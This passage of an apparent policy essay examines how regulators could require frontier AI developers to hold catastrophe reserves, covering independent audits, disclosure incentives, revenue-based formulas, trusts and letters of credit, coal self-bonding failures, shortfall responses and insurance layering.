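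A regulator that compares developers' assessments can find an outlier, such as the only developer to omit cyberattacks, but not a risk that all of them have missed. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular risk. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is only 0.03%. But they hire from the same small group of people and read the same research. If 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot they all share, the chance rises to about 15%. Agreement among the five is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent, and a regulator would learn more by also consulting a few critics from outside the industry.

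Independent validation carries over to AI developers in principle, but it requires a suitable validator. OpenAI's blueprint would have large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Khan notes that the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and that hardly any organisations are qualified to do the work. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its published reports were complete or its redactions justified. A reserve audit with similar limits could pass a developer that had faithfully applied a bad method for calculating its reserves.

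Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle. Government assessors would be more independent of the developers financially but not personally, because the small pool of necessary experts comes mostly from the labs. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

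Lawmakers are moving slowly towards compulsory audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California has created a class of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits. The California governor's November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training and release. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require audits by state-licensed firms.

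Extra charges for weak governance probably transfer best from banking to AI. A regulator can see that a developer reported three incidents late or ignored an auditor's warning for a year, and it can increase the required reserve until the developer fixes the problem, without having to estimate any probabilities. But developers may respond by tidying their paperwork instead of making better decisions. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. An inspector who checked only whether committees had met and signed their minutes would have missed it.

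### Why a developer might keep quiet

Most of these checks work better if the developer is candid, but candour could be expensive. Suppose its staff think of a plausible new scenario that would add $10 billion to the reserve. If each dollar of reserve costs the developer eight cents a year, net of what the money earns, writing the scenario down costs $800 million a year. The staff could avoid this without lying, by deciding that the scenario needs more research or by discussing it in a meeting where nobody takes notes.

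Written estimates could also help victims in court. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American ruling against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugboats had no radio either, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A developer's assessment could give victims' lawyers the figures for a similar comparison. If it showed that a $1 billion safety measure would have prevented $2.5 billion of expected harm, and the developer had not bought the measure, the assessment, signed by the board, would give the victims much of their negligence case.

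California and New York laws exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. This keeps them from journalists and competitors, but neither law expressly prevents a victim's lawyer from demanding them in a lawsuit.

Kierans and colleagues think thorough records reduce a developer's legal exposure overall, because they show that it took care. They cite research on the nuclear industry with judges, lawyers and insurers, which seems to be evidence of what professionals expect rather than a comparison of verdicts. Although records could help a developer that acted on its own warnings, they could ruin one that did not. A developer that isn't sure whether it will act on its warnings therefore has a reason to write less.

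### Making disclosure worthwhile

The narrowest legal protection would stop victims from using the assessment itself as evidence of negligence, but still let them obtain the underlying logs, test results and emails. Developers would have one less reason to leave risks out of the assessment, but some victims would lose their best evidence. That loss would matter less under strict liability, because victims would not have to prove negligence.

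*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much bigger concession. Developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, and those that met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This might well make developers more open with their overseers. But if a customer used a protected developer's model to make a virus, the victims would have no tort claim against the developer, and a reserve for that risk would have nobody to pay. A lawmaker who wanted both the protection and a usable reserve would need to keep the developer liable up to the size of the reserve, or let victims claim on it without suing.

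California's law on state-approved verifiers is more cautious. Moses describes an audit under that law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A developer gets some legal benefit from inviting an audit, but a court can still find the developer liable.

Penalties would have to be far larger than they are now. If leaving out the new scenario saves a developer $800 million a year and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the omission each year, a fine deters the developer only if it is above $8 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers could make discovery more likely, and at a 40% chance the fine needed falls to $2 billion. AGORA's text of SB 53 shows that California already protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations of that law, but a reserve law would have to extend the protection to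 employees who report a hidden scenario or a misleading estimate.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exception is sensible, but almost any estimate could fit within it when honest experts disagree by a factor of ten. A regulator would find it much easier to prove that a developer had left out an incident, a failed test or a scenario that its own staff had written up. The regulator should therefore penalize such omissions heavily, but respond to a low estimate by disputing the size of the reserve.

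A regulator could use conservative defaults to make withholding information expensive for a developer, without having to prove wrongdoing. It might start from the largest reserve the law allows and reduce it only where the developer supplied evidence, just as a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

The developer would still prefer to disclose only favorable results. If it commissioned five attacks on its safeguards, each with a 50% chance of finding nothing, it would have a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result to send to the regulator. The regulator could prevent this by making developers register each test before running it and submit every result. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason. The rule would not cover tests that a developer chose never to run, so the regulator would also need a list of compulsory tests.

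### A number or a process

If a developer passed every inspection, the regulator would know that it had kept honest records, tested its model properly and drawn up a sensible list of risks. That is a lot more than regulators know today, but the regulator still couldn't choose between a reserve of $20 billion and one of $73 billion, because both would be consistent with everything it had checked.

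The regulator could verify the developer's process and many of the facts behind its estimate, and it could reject a figure that contradicted those facts. For example, if the regulator's testers got past the safeguards three times as often as the developer had claimed, the developer would have to revise its estimate or explain why the difference did not matter. But many different figures could pass these checks. Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem when they set capital for misconduct that nobody has discovered yet, and they rely mainly on judgement.

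Approval could mislead investors, customers and courts into thinking that an official had confirmed the $20 billion, and the developer would have an incentive to let them believe it. To prevent this, the regulator could publish, next to the total, which lines it had inspected, which it had tested and which it had accepted on the developer's word. It would then have to defend the size of the reserve as a decision about how much risk to leave with the public, and lawmakers might reasonably want to make part of that decision themselves.

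## Setting the reserve, holding the money and acting on a shortfall

A regulator that can't tell whether $20 billion or $73 billion is right still has to require some amount. Lawmakers could write a formula, let the developer propose a figure that the regulator can raise, or fix a sum in law. They also have to make sure the money is still there after a catastrophe, and decide what happens to a developer whose reserve falls short.

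### A percentage of revenue

In 2026 Peter Chatwell, a former macro trader at an investment bank, proposed a formula on the forum LessWrong. Each developer would hold in reserve a percentage of its token revenue, and the percentage would depend on the type of model. Token revenue is the money a developer earns from selling its models' output, usually priced by the token, a short piece of text.

| Tier | Type of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
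|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% |
| 2 | General-purpose, after standard evaluations and thorough outside attempts to break it | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

Chatwell offers the percentages only as an illustration, but we can apply them to Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualized, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If all of that counts as token revenue from the top tier, the reserve would be between $13.6 billion and $23.8 billion.

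The formula clearly rewards developers for making a model easier to check. If Anthropic could move all its revenue from the 20% tier to the 10% tier, it would free $6.8 billion. Chatwell expects investors to notice such differences and value safer developers more highly. However, the formula still depends on someone's judgement about which tier a model belongs in, and that judgement will be disputed.

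Revenue is a reasonable guide to the risk of a fault that hits thousands of paying customers at once, but a poor guide to most other catastrophes. A terrorist who uses a model to help make a virus might pay only $20 a month for the subscription. A model still in testing earns nothing, yet it could escape or be stolen. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns little or nothing from the copies other people run, although some of those people will remove the safeguards. The formula could therefore require almost no reserve for an unreleased model or an open one.

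Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same percentages would have given a reserve of about $1.1 billion to $2.0 billion. The company's models may well have become more dangerous since then, but it would be a coincidence if the danger had grown exactly as fast as sales. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At an annual rate, that would lower the reserve by $480 million to $840 million, even though cheaper models probably attract more use.

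The tiers have problems too. A formal proof can show that an output meets a written specification, but it can't show that nobody will misuse the output. A specialised protein-design tool might qualify for the lowest tier and still help somebody make a weapon. Chatwell accepts that proofs alone don't establish that a model is safe, and would combine them with other tests.

A formula could instead use training compute, which the EU's AI Act uses to determine which models face extra duties. This would cover unreleased models and open ones. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so lawmakers would have to keep revising the formula's numbers.

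### The developer's figure, a fixed sum, or both

The table applies each method to three invented developers, all with equally capable models.

| $ billion | Annual token revenue | Formula (20%) | Developer's figure plus add-on | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to its model | 68 | 13.6 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 25 |
| Developer giving away its model's weights | 1 | 0.2 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 25 |
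| Developer still testing its model | 0 | 0 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 25 |

Only the method with an add-on can take account of how each developer uses its model, but it also depends most heavily on the regulator. The developer has a strong incentive to propose a low figure, and if it proposes $5 billion and the regulator adds $20 billion, the developer will probably go to court. The regulator would then have to defend an estimate that neither side can prove. Judges might accept that the add-on is a matter for expert judgement, as bank supervisors' add-ons largely are, but only if the law clearly says so.

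A fixed sum avoids that dispute and gives a developer no reason to hide its worst scenarios, because writing them down doesn't raise the sum. But it doesn't reward safety, since a careful developer and a reckless one need the same $25 billion. Lawmakers would have to choose the sum with no better evidence than the regulator has, and they might then leave it unchanged for twenty years.

A combination seems better than any of the three. The law could set a few steps, such as $5 billion, $20 billion and $50 billion, and specify which kinds of model put a developer on the lowest step even if it has no revenue. The regulator would place each developer on a step after reading its assessment. It would start at the top and move down only when the developer supplied evidence. Wide steps make sense because nobody can tell a $20 billion risk from a $25 billion one. The steps also leave lawmakers to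 decide how much of a loss the public would bear. In the $73 billion scenario, the top step would leave $23 billion for somebody else to cover.

When the reserve is set in steps, a small change in assessed risk can cause a large change in the amount required. A developer just above the line between the $20 billion and $50 billion steps could cut its required reserve by $30 billion by getting one test result reinterpreted, and it would hire good lawyers to argue for that. The regulator could reduce this incentive by phasing in each increase, but then the reserve would lag behind the risk.

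### What a large developer could afford

Anthropic could already fund the reserve that Chatwell's formula produces. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, according to Nolan, and the reserve would take 9% to 16% of that. Its IPO in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Only two non-bank companies had more cash at the end of June, according to Williams' *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

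Much of this money is already committed to other uses. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Williams thinks the company will easily pay if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if growth slows. The liquidity figure also includes a credit line, and lenders often keep the right to refuse a loan when the borrower is in trouble.

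A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer with plenty of cash this year will still have it when victims win their cases. Nor can it rely on the company's market value, because a catastrophe could wipe out much of that value overnight. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), which is 75 times a $20 billion reserve. But after a catastrophe, customers might leave, governments might shut the model down, and nobody would know how large the damages would be.

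A developer worth $1.5 trillion could raise $100 billion by selling new shares that amount to about 6% of the enlarged company. If a catastrophe has cut its value by 90%, the new shares would have to amount to 40%, and investors may refuse to buy at any price until the claims are settled. Traders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a debtor is least able to pay when it owes the most.

The same event would probably hurt other AI developers, since governments might restrict the whole industry, and it could also hurt their chip suppliers. A reserve should therefore exclude shares in the developer itself, other AI developers and their chip suppliers. Short-term government bonds would be suitable.

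Accounting capital can also mislead. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because its convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) had risen in value. The notes rose because investors thought the business was worth more, yet the charge reduced the company's accounting capital. A rule that measured the reserve by accounting capital would have treated that higher valuation as a loss of safety.

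### Why the accounts will not show the liability

A developer cannot meet the rule by recording a $20 billion liability for future catastrophes. IAS 37 and the American standard, ASC 450, both forbid this because the events have not happened yet. ASC 450 allows a company to record a loss only if the company probably incurred it by the date of the accounts and can reasonably estimate the amount.

"Probable" means more likely than not under IAS 37, and American accountants usually require a higher probability under ASC 450. Even a 90% chance of a catastrophe next year would not be enough to record a liability under either standard. ASC 450 also prohibits reserves for general business risks, and a company can't record a liability just because it has chosen not to buy insurance.

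The standards do allow a company to label part of its retained profits as "appropriated" for a particular purpose. The label does not change who can claim the company's assets, so the developer could spend the cash and still keep the label.

A government can still require a reserve. It can legally oblige a developer to put $20 billion of assets under somebody else's control, even if the developer has no matching liability. The developer's accounts would then show $20 billion of restricted assets. Its capital would stay the same, and the transfer would not be an expense, because the developer still benefits from the money if nothing goes wrong.

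Even after an incident, a developer's accounts can understate what it owes. Suppose lawyers agree that the developer will have to pay between $5 billion and $50 billion, and no figure in that range is more likely than another. The developer records the minimum, $5 billion, under the American rule and the midpoint, $27.5 billion, under the international rule. A regulator that waited for the accounts to show a shortfall could miss most of it under the American rule, so it should estimate the claims itself as soon as an incident happens.

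### Who gets paid when a developer fails

Whether victims can collect depends on the form of the reserve. Here are the four main forms:

- **Ordinary equity.** The developer just has to own more than it owes. Nobody sets any assets aside for victims.
- **A segregated trust.** An independent trustee holds cash and bonds for victims, and the developer can't withdraw them without the regulator's permission.
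- **A letter of credit.** A bank promises to pay the regulator or a trustee on presentation of agreed documents, then recovers the money from the developer if it can.
- **A parent guarantee.** The company that owns the developer promises to pay what the developer can't.

To see the difference, suppose a developer collapses after a catastrophe. All its assets together fetch $60 billion. It owes $20 billion to lenders who have first claim on its data centres. Victims have won $100 billion, and companies that had agreed to supply computing power claim another $100 billion for broken contracts. The developer's reserve was $20 billion.

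| Form of reserve | Victims receive ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | 20 |
| Segregated trust | 29 |
| Letter of credit, bank has taken $20 billion of collateral | 29 |
| Letter of credit, bank has taken no collateral | 36 |
| Guarantee from a parent that owns nothing else | 20 |

With ordinary equity, the secured lenders take their $20 billion, and $40 billion is left for $200 billion of other claims. Victims get 20 cents on the dollar, as do the computing suppliers. For a developer with commitments like Anthropic's, the suppliers' claims could be far larger than the victims', although the suppliers would have to subtract what they could earn by selling the capacity to someone else.

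With a trust, victims receive the trust's $20 billion before anyone else and share what remains of the developer's other assets. The trust has to be irrevocable. The developer also has to fund it early, because American bankruptcy courts can sometimes reverse payments a company made shortly before it failed, and a last-minute top-up might end up with the other creditors.

American courts generally treat a letter of credit as the bank's own promise, so the developer's bankruptcy doesn't stop the payment. If the bank took no collateral, victims are better off at the bank's expense, because it pays $20 billion and recovers only $4 billion. Banks would therefore want a large fee or collateral, and collateral would leave the other creditors in the same position as a trust would. Letters of credit also expire, often after a year. The rule should let the regulator demand the full amount if the bank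 decides not to renew, since a bank that has become nervous about a developer may know something the regulator doesn't.

A parent guarantee could be valuable if a large, diversified technology company owns the developer, but it is worthless if the parent is a holding company with no other business, as in the last row. Even a diversified parent might sell cloud services that depend on the same model, so it could lose revenue when the developer needs the guarantee.

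The trust looks best as the main way to hold the reserve, with letters of credit covering part of it. Ordinary equity might also be worth requiring because it gives shareholders more to lose, but the regulator shouldn't count it towards the money for victims.

### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

American coal mining provides a precedent for a reserve that consists only of a company's general finances. A 1977 law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to give regulators a financial guarantee for the cost. States can let a company "self-bond", meaning the guarantee is the company's own promise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

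To qualify, a company needed a record of solvency and either a bond rating of A or higher, a net worth of at least $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. It could self-bond for up to 25% of its tangible net worth. When federal officials approved these rules in 1983, they thought some coal companies were unlikely to go bankrupt, and they wanted rules that regulators could apply without hiring financial experts.

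Three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. These guarantees failed together because demand for coal had fallen. According to Mining Technology, bankrupt companies produced around half of American coal at the time.

The 25% limit made a company's financial trouble worse because it fell with the company's net worth. Suppose a company with a net worth of $4 billion self-bonds for the full $1 billion allowed. If its net worth falls to $1 billion, its limit falls to $250 million, and it has to find $750 million of outside security when banks are least willing to provide it.

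In 2015, for example, Wyoming decided that one company no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company entered bankruptcy without doing so. Wyoming could have stopped the mining, but the company would then have had no revenue to pay for the clean-up. The state let it continue without a valid guarantee and accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, in case of liquidation. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

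By October 2017 the three coal companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, according to an Interior Department review that GAO cites. They survived because they could shed debts and keep selling coal, but a developer whose model had just caused thousands of deaths might not be able to keep selling its products.

Two of the companies, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal, also sought to shed clean-up liabilities in bankruptcy court, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016). Coal companies owe benefits to miners with black lung disease too, and some had self-insured. A fact sheet from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020) reports GAO's finding that three bankruptcies since 2014, including Alpha's, had moved $865 million of these liabilities to a public trust fund. Injured miners resemble the victims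 of an AI catastrophe more closely than damaged land does, and the public did become liable for their benefits.

Regulators often lacked the information to foresee a company's financial trouble. Companies submitted past accounts, which could be out of date. A subsidiary did not have to reveal its parent's finances, even though a struggling parent could draw on the subsidiary's assets. The 25% limit applied nationally, but each state mostly looked at its own mines and might not know what a company had promised elsewhere. A developer could similarly cite the same $20 billion to several governments, unless those governments kept a common register.

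Outside guarantees were not always large enough. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees of all kinds between July 2007 and June 2016. Leaving aside states' pooled schemes, the money covered the clean-up in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and officials did not yet know about the rest. Regulators were estimating the cost of moving earth and planting trees, which is much easier than estimating the damages from an engineered virus.

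GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding. The federal agency responsible for metal mining on public land had already banned it in 2001, after similar bankruptcies. Coal was the only mining or energy activity compared in GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) that still allowed it. *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026) reports that two Appalachian groups opposed new federal guidelines in September 2026 for coal companies that insure themselves against black lung claims. The groups think the guidelines would weaken protections. An AI reserve rule would face the same pressure to allow self-guarantees, because they cost companies almost nothing until one of the companies fails.

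Coal mining also shows that an obligation needs a deadline. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reports that hundreds of mines have produced no coal for years and still await the clean-up that the law requires. A reserve rule should specify what counts as a claim and how soon the trustee must start paying. Otherwise, a developer could keep its money from being paid out by contesting every step.

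### Responding to a shortfall

Sonbul Iskender and colleagues explain that when a bank's capital falls into its buffer, automatic limits on payouts tighten in four bands. The bank must retain 40% of its earnings in the highest band and all of them in the lowest.

Limits on dividends would do little to a company that doesn't pay any. One heading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is "There Will Be No Dividends". A developer's money mostly goes on computing power and staff, so a ladder of responses for AI has to restrict spending as well. The thresholds here are invented:

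| Reserve available, as a share of the requirement | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 90–100% | Developer notifies the regulator and submits a plan to refill the reserve. No dividends, buybacks or executive bonuses |
| 70–90% | No new long-term computing contracts without the regulator's approval |
| 40–70% | No release of a more capable model, and no publication of weights |
| Below 40% | No large training runs. Tighter limits on the riskiest uses of existing models |

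The early steps save money, and the later ones also reduce danger. Existing services come last because they bring in the revenue that refills the reserve. The Wyoming case also supports this order, because the state's only real threat was to shut the company down, which it understandably didn't do. A regulator would find it just as hard to switch off a model that hospitals use every day, but could more easily delay the next model, which nobody depends on yet.

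The steps should be automatic for the same reason. A regulator with discretion may always find a good argument for waiting another month. Automatic limits can be too harsh in an unusual case, so the law could let the regulator briefly suspend a limit if it published its reasons.

The order makes less sense when the requirement rises because the developer has built a more dangerous model. Suppose a new model moves a developer from the $20 billion step to the $50 billion step. Its $20 billion trust now covers only 40% of the requirement, and cancelling bonuses would do little to close the gap. The developer should have to fund the higher amount before it starts training, or at the latest before it gives the model access to outside systems. A Utah official gave GAO a small example of a demand that came too late. In 2014 the state asked a coal company to add about $195,000 to its $445,000 guarantee.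 The company had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013, and it never paid.

The reserve exists to pay victims, but a payout also depletes it. A developer that pays out $15 billion from a $20 billion trust drops to the bottom of the ladder and has to stop its training runs. It probably should stop until somebody understands what caused the catastrophe, even if this might look like a punishment for paying promptly. If it continued as before, only $5 billion would be left for the victims of a second catastrophe. Banks have more freedom to use their buffers because supervisors want them to keep lending in a crisis, whereas society has no equally urgent need for a developer to keep training new models.

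At the bottom of the ladder, when a developer goes bankrupt, the regulator needs a plan for its model. Creditors would want to sell the developer's most valuable asset to the highest bidder, and that asset might be the weights of a dangerous model. The law should let the regulator veto a buyer, and it should make someone responsible for keeping the weights secure in the meantime. A small part of the reserve could pay for the computers and staff this requires.

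### What a reserve costs, and whom

If each dollar in the reserve costs the developer eight cents a year, as in an earlier example, holding the amounts from Chatwell's top tier would cost Anthropic $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or 1.6% to 2.8% of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, so the cost would equal roughly a tenth to a fifth of its adjusted operating profit. The true cost would be lower for as long as the company kept that much idle cash anyway, and higher if it had to give up computing power it badly wanted.

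Developers would pass some of the reserve's cost on in higher prices and change their plans to avoid the rest. The bank lobby group AFME, in *Supervisory capital policy* (2023), reports evidence that banks adjust their balance sheets and risks in response to Pillar 2 requirements, although it was arguing against overlapping requirements. The reserve rule is meant to cause some adjustment. A developer that cancels a release because the reserve would cost more than the model could earn has responded as it should, provided that the regulator has measured the risk roughly correctly.

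A fixed reserve would burden smaller companies far more than large ones. A $20 billion reserve is 1.3% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but twice the value of one worth $10 billion. This could leave the market to the handful of developers that are already rich, which would then have more power over prices and the government. They might support a high requirement for that reason.

Small developers should face the same reserve requirement as large ones if their models are equally dangerous. A start-up with $10 billion can't pay for a catastrophe either, and it has less to lose than a large company. Applying the rule only to frontier models would still spare most smaller companies, since few of them train such models. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model could rely on that company's reserve, as long as it hasn't removed the safeguards. A start-up that trains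 a frontier model has probably already raised billions of dollars, and it could buy a letter of credit or share the cost with others instead of funding a trust alone.

A developer could also avoid the requirement by moving. A coal mine has to stay where the coal is, but a company can train a model in another country and sell it over the internet. The law should therefore apply to any developer that offers a model in the country, wherever it trained the model, and require it to hold the reserve in a trust that the country's own courts can reach. A large market would have much more leverage than a small country, because few developers would give up American or European customers to avoid a cost of 2% or 3% of revenue.

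A government cannot use market access as leverage over a foreign developer that publishes weights for free and sells nothing. A country that bans a model can also still be hit by a virus that somebody made with it. If a strict reserve rule pushed training towards places with weak safety rules, it could increase the danger and leave less money for victims. It is hard to guess how many developers would leave, and their own predictions are weak evidence because they benefit from sounding ready to go. A common minimum requirement across the countries with most of the computing power would help more than a perfect rule in any one of them.

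### Whether a full reserve becomes permission

A coal company posts its guarantee to get its mining permit. This works because the company can usually make the land usable again afterwards. If an AI developer came to see its reserve in the same way, its executives might treat "fully reserved" as the answer to any question about safety, and politicians might find that answer convenient.

Holding a reserve can leave a developer paying for only a fraction of the risk it imposes. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with $500 billion of harm and a 1% annual chance, a $20 billion reserve would cover 4% of the harm. Holding it would cost the developer $1.6 billion a year, less than a third of the expected harm of $5 billion a year. Most of that $1.6 billion would be the cost of tying up the developer's own money, and victims would not receive it.

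The holding cost also stays the same however careful the developer is, unless the regulator moves it to a different step. A developer that has already filled the trust might decide that it may as well use the capacity it has paid for. The prospect of losing the $20 billion would still deter it considerably, but that deterrent would be weaker if the developer relied on insurance or on a bank that took no collateral.

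Lawmakers can reduce the danger by separating decisions about safety from decisions about money. A developer should need a full reserve to release a frontier model, but having one should never be enough to permit release, and it should give the developer no defence in court. It would help if different officials made the two kinds of decision, so that nobody could accept a weak safeguard in exchange for another $10 billion in reserve. They would still need to share information, because a failed safety test should raise the required reserve. For a model that might permanently escape human control, the official responsible for safety should decide without considering how much money the trust holds.

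## Paying for losses larger than one developer's reserve

When Anthropic filed the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026, it told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities an AI incident could create (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). One insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

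Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But the amounts insurers have agreed to cover so far support what Anthropic wrote about capacity.

### What insurers will cover today

Private insurance adds almost nothing to what the richest developers could pay themselves. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Anthropic's own funds are more than 400 times that amount, by Mowshowitz's count. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed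 that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

Insurers are also excluding AI-related claims from the policies they sell to other companies. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might leave a company without coverage for a claim. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to apply them.

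Most of these policies belong to companies that use AI, but the exclusions could still increase what a developer has to pay. If a hospital has no cover and can't pay its share of a judgment, victims will turn to the developer where the law lets them collect the whole amount from any liable company.

CSIS attributes insurers' retreat mainly to two problems. Insurers can't see how a customer uses AI, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurance works best when losses occur separately, so that premiums from many customers pay for the claims of a few.

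An insurer that has to pay claims has a good reason to inspect its customers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that American car insurers fund a body that rates cars for safety, and suggests that compulsory liability insurance would create a similar monitor for AI. But an insurer that could lose $300 million will spend much less on inspections than one that could lose $20 billion.

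### Stacking the layers

Insurers often divide a large risk into layers, each of which pays only after the one below it runs out. Suppose courts award $200 billion to the victims of a catastrophe. The amounts in the table are invented, but the figures for private insurance and bonds are close to the most anyone expects those markets to supply at first.

| Layer | Pays ($ billion) | Who loses the money | Who has a reason to monitor the developer |
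|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's reserve | 20 | Developer | Its shareholders |
| Private insurance | 0.5 | Insurers | Insurers |
| Catastrophe bonds | 0.5 | Bond investors | Bond investors, before they buy |
| Mutual insurer | 50 | All the developers | Rivals, through the mutual's inspectors |
| Developer's other assets | 29 | Its shareholders and creditors | Its shareholders and lenders |
| Joint liability | 50 | Surviving rivals | Rivals |
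| State | 50 | Taxpayers | Regulators |

Losses come out of the developer's reserve before insurance pays, because the developer would have less to lose from a small catastrophe if insurance paid first. Car insurance has deductibles for the same reason.

### Compulsory insurance without captives

Trout wants governments to make frontier developers buy insurance, but only under strict conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk and could gain business from such a law. The company did not fund the research, most of which Trout summarises in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

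Trout argues that an insurance law should apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more from an insurer with a high credit rating, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout considers it bad design to make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms, because insurers would compete for the ordinary risks and exclude the catastrophic ones.

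It also could not be a "pure captive", an insurance company that covers only the company that owns it. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered them. But a captive brings in no outside money. If a developer pays $2 billion into its captive and the captive later pays that money to victims, the developer's group has lost $2 billion, just as it would have without the captive. The captive's managers also answer to the company they are supposed to check. A captive might still be a reasonable place to keep a developer's own reserve, if the regulator controlled withdrawals.

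Trout has the same objection to a rule that only requires a developer to hold enough assets. Such a rule does nothing about overconfident founders, or about safety research that would benefit every developer but that none wants to fund alone. This is a fair criticism of relying on a reserve alone, although a reserve does keep the developer's own money at stake. Having the reserve pay first and insurance cover losses above it would keep some of the advantages of each.

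Cover of $2 billion is only a tenth of a $20 billion reserve, so Trout's law would do little to compensate the victims of a very large catastrophe. Its main benefit would be to give a specialised insurer a reason to inspect developers.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one well enough to charge them different premiums. Trout answers that an insurer can refuse cover unless the developer adopts particular safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's business would discourage it from expanding too fast. That seems right, but such a premium, like a reserve based on revenue, does not reward care.

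Trout also accepts that private oversight could crowd out public regulation. Under a negligence rule, an insurer with no competitors might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge a defendant against common practice in its industry. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance would work better with strict liability.

Trout expects insurers to offer very little cover above $500 million per developer. The government would first encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, it could make insurance companies offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. In American nuclear power, a joint pool called American Nuclear Insurers covers some risks, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers others.

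### What a mutual would change

A mutual charges each member according to its risk and returns any surplus to the members. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for Trout's company, argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that an AI mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

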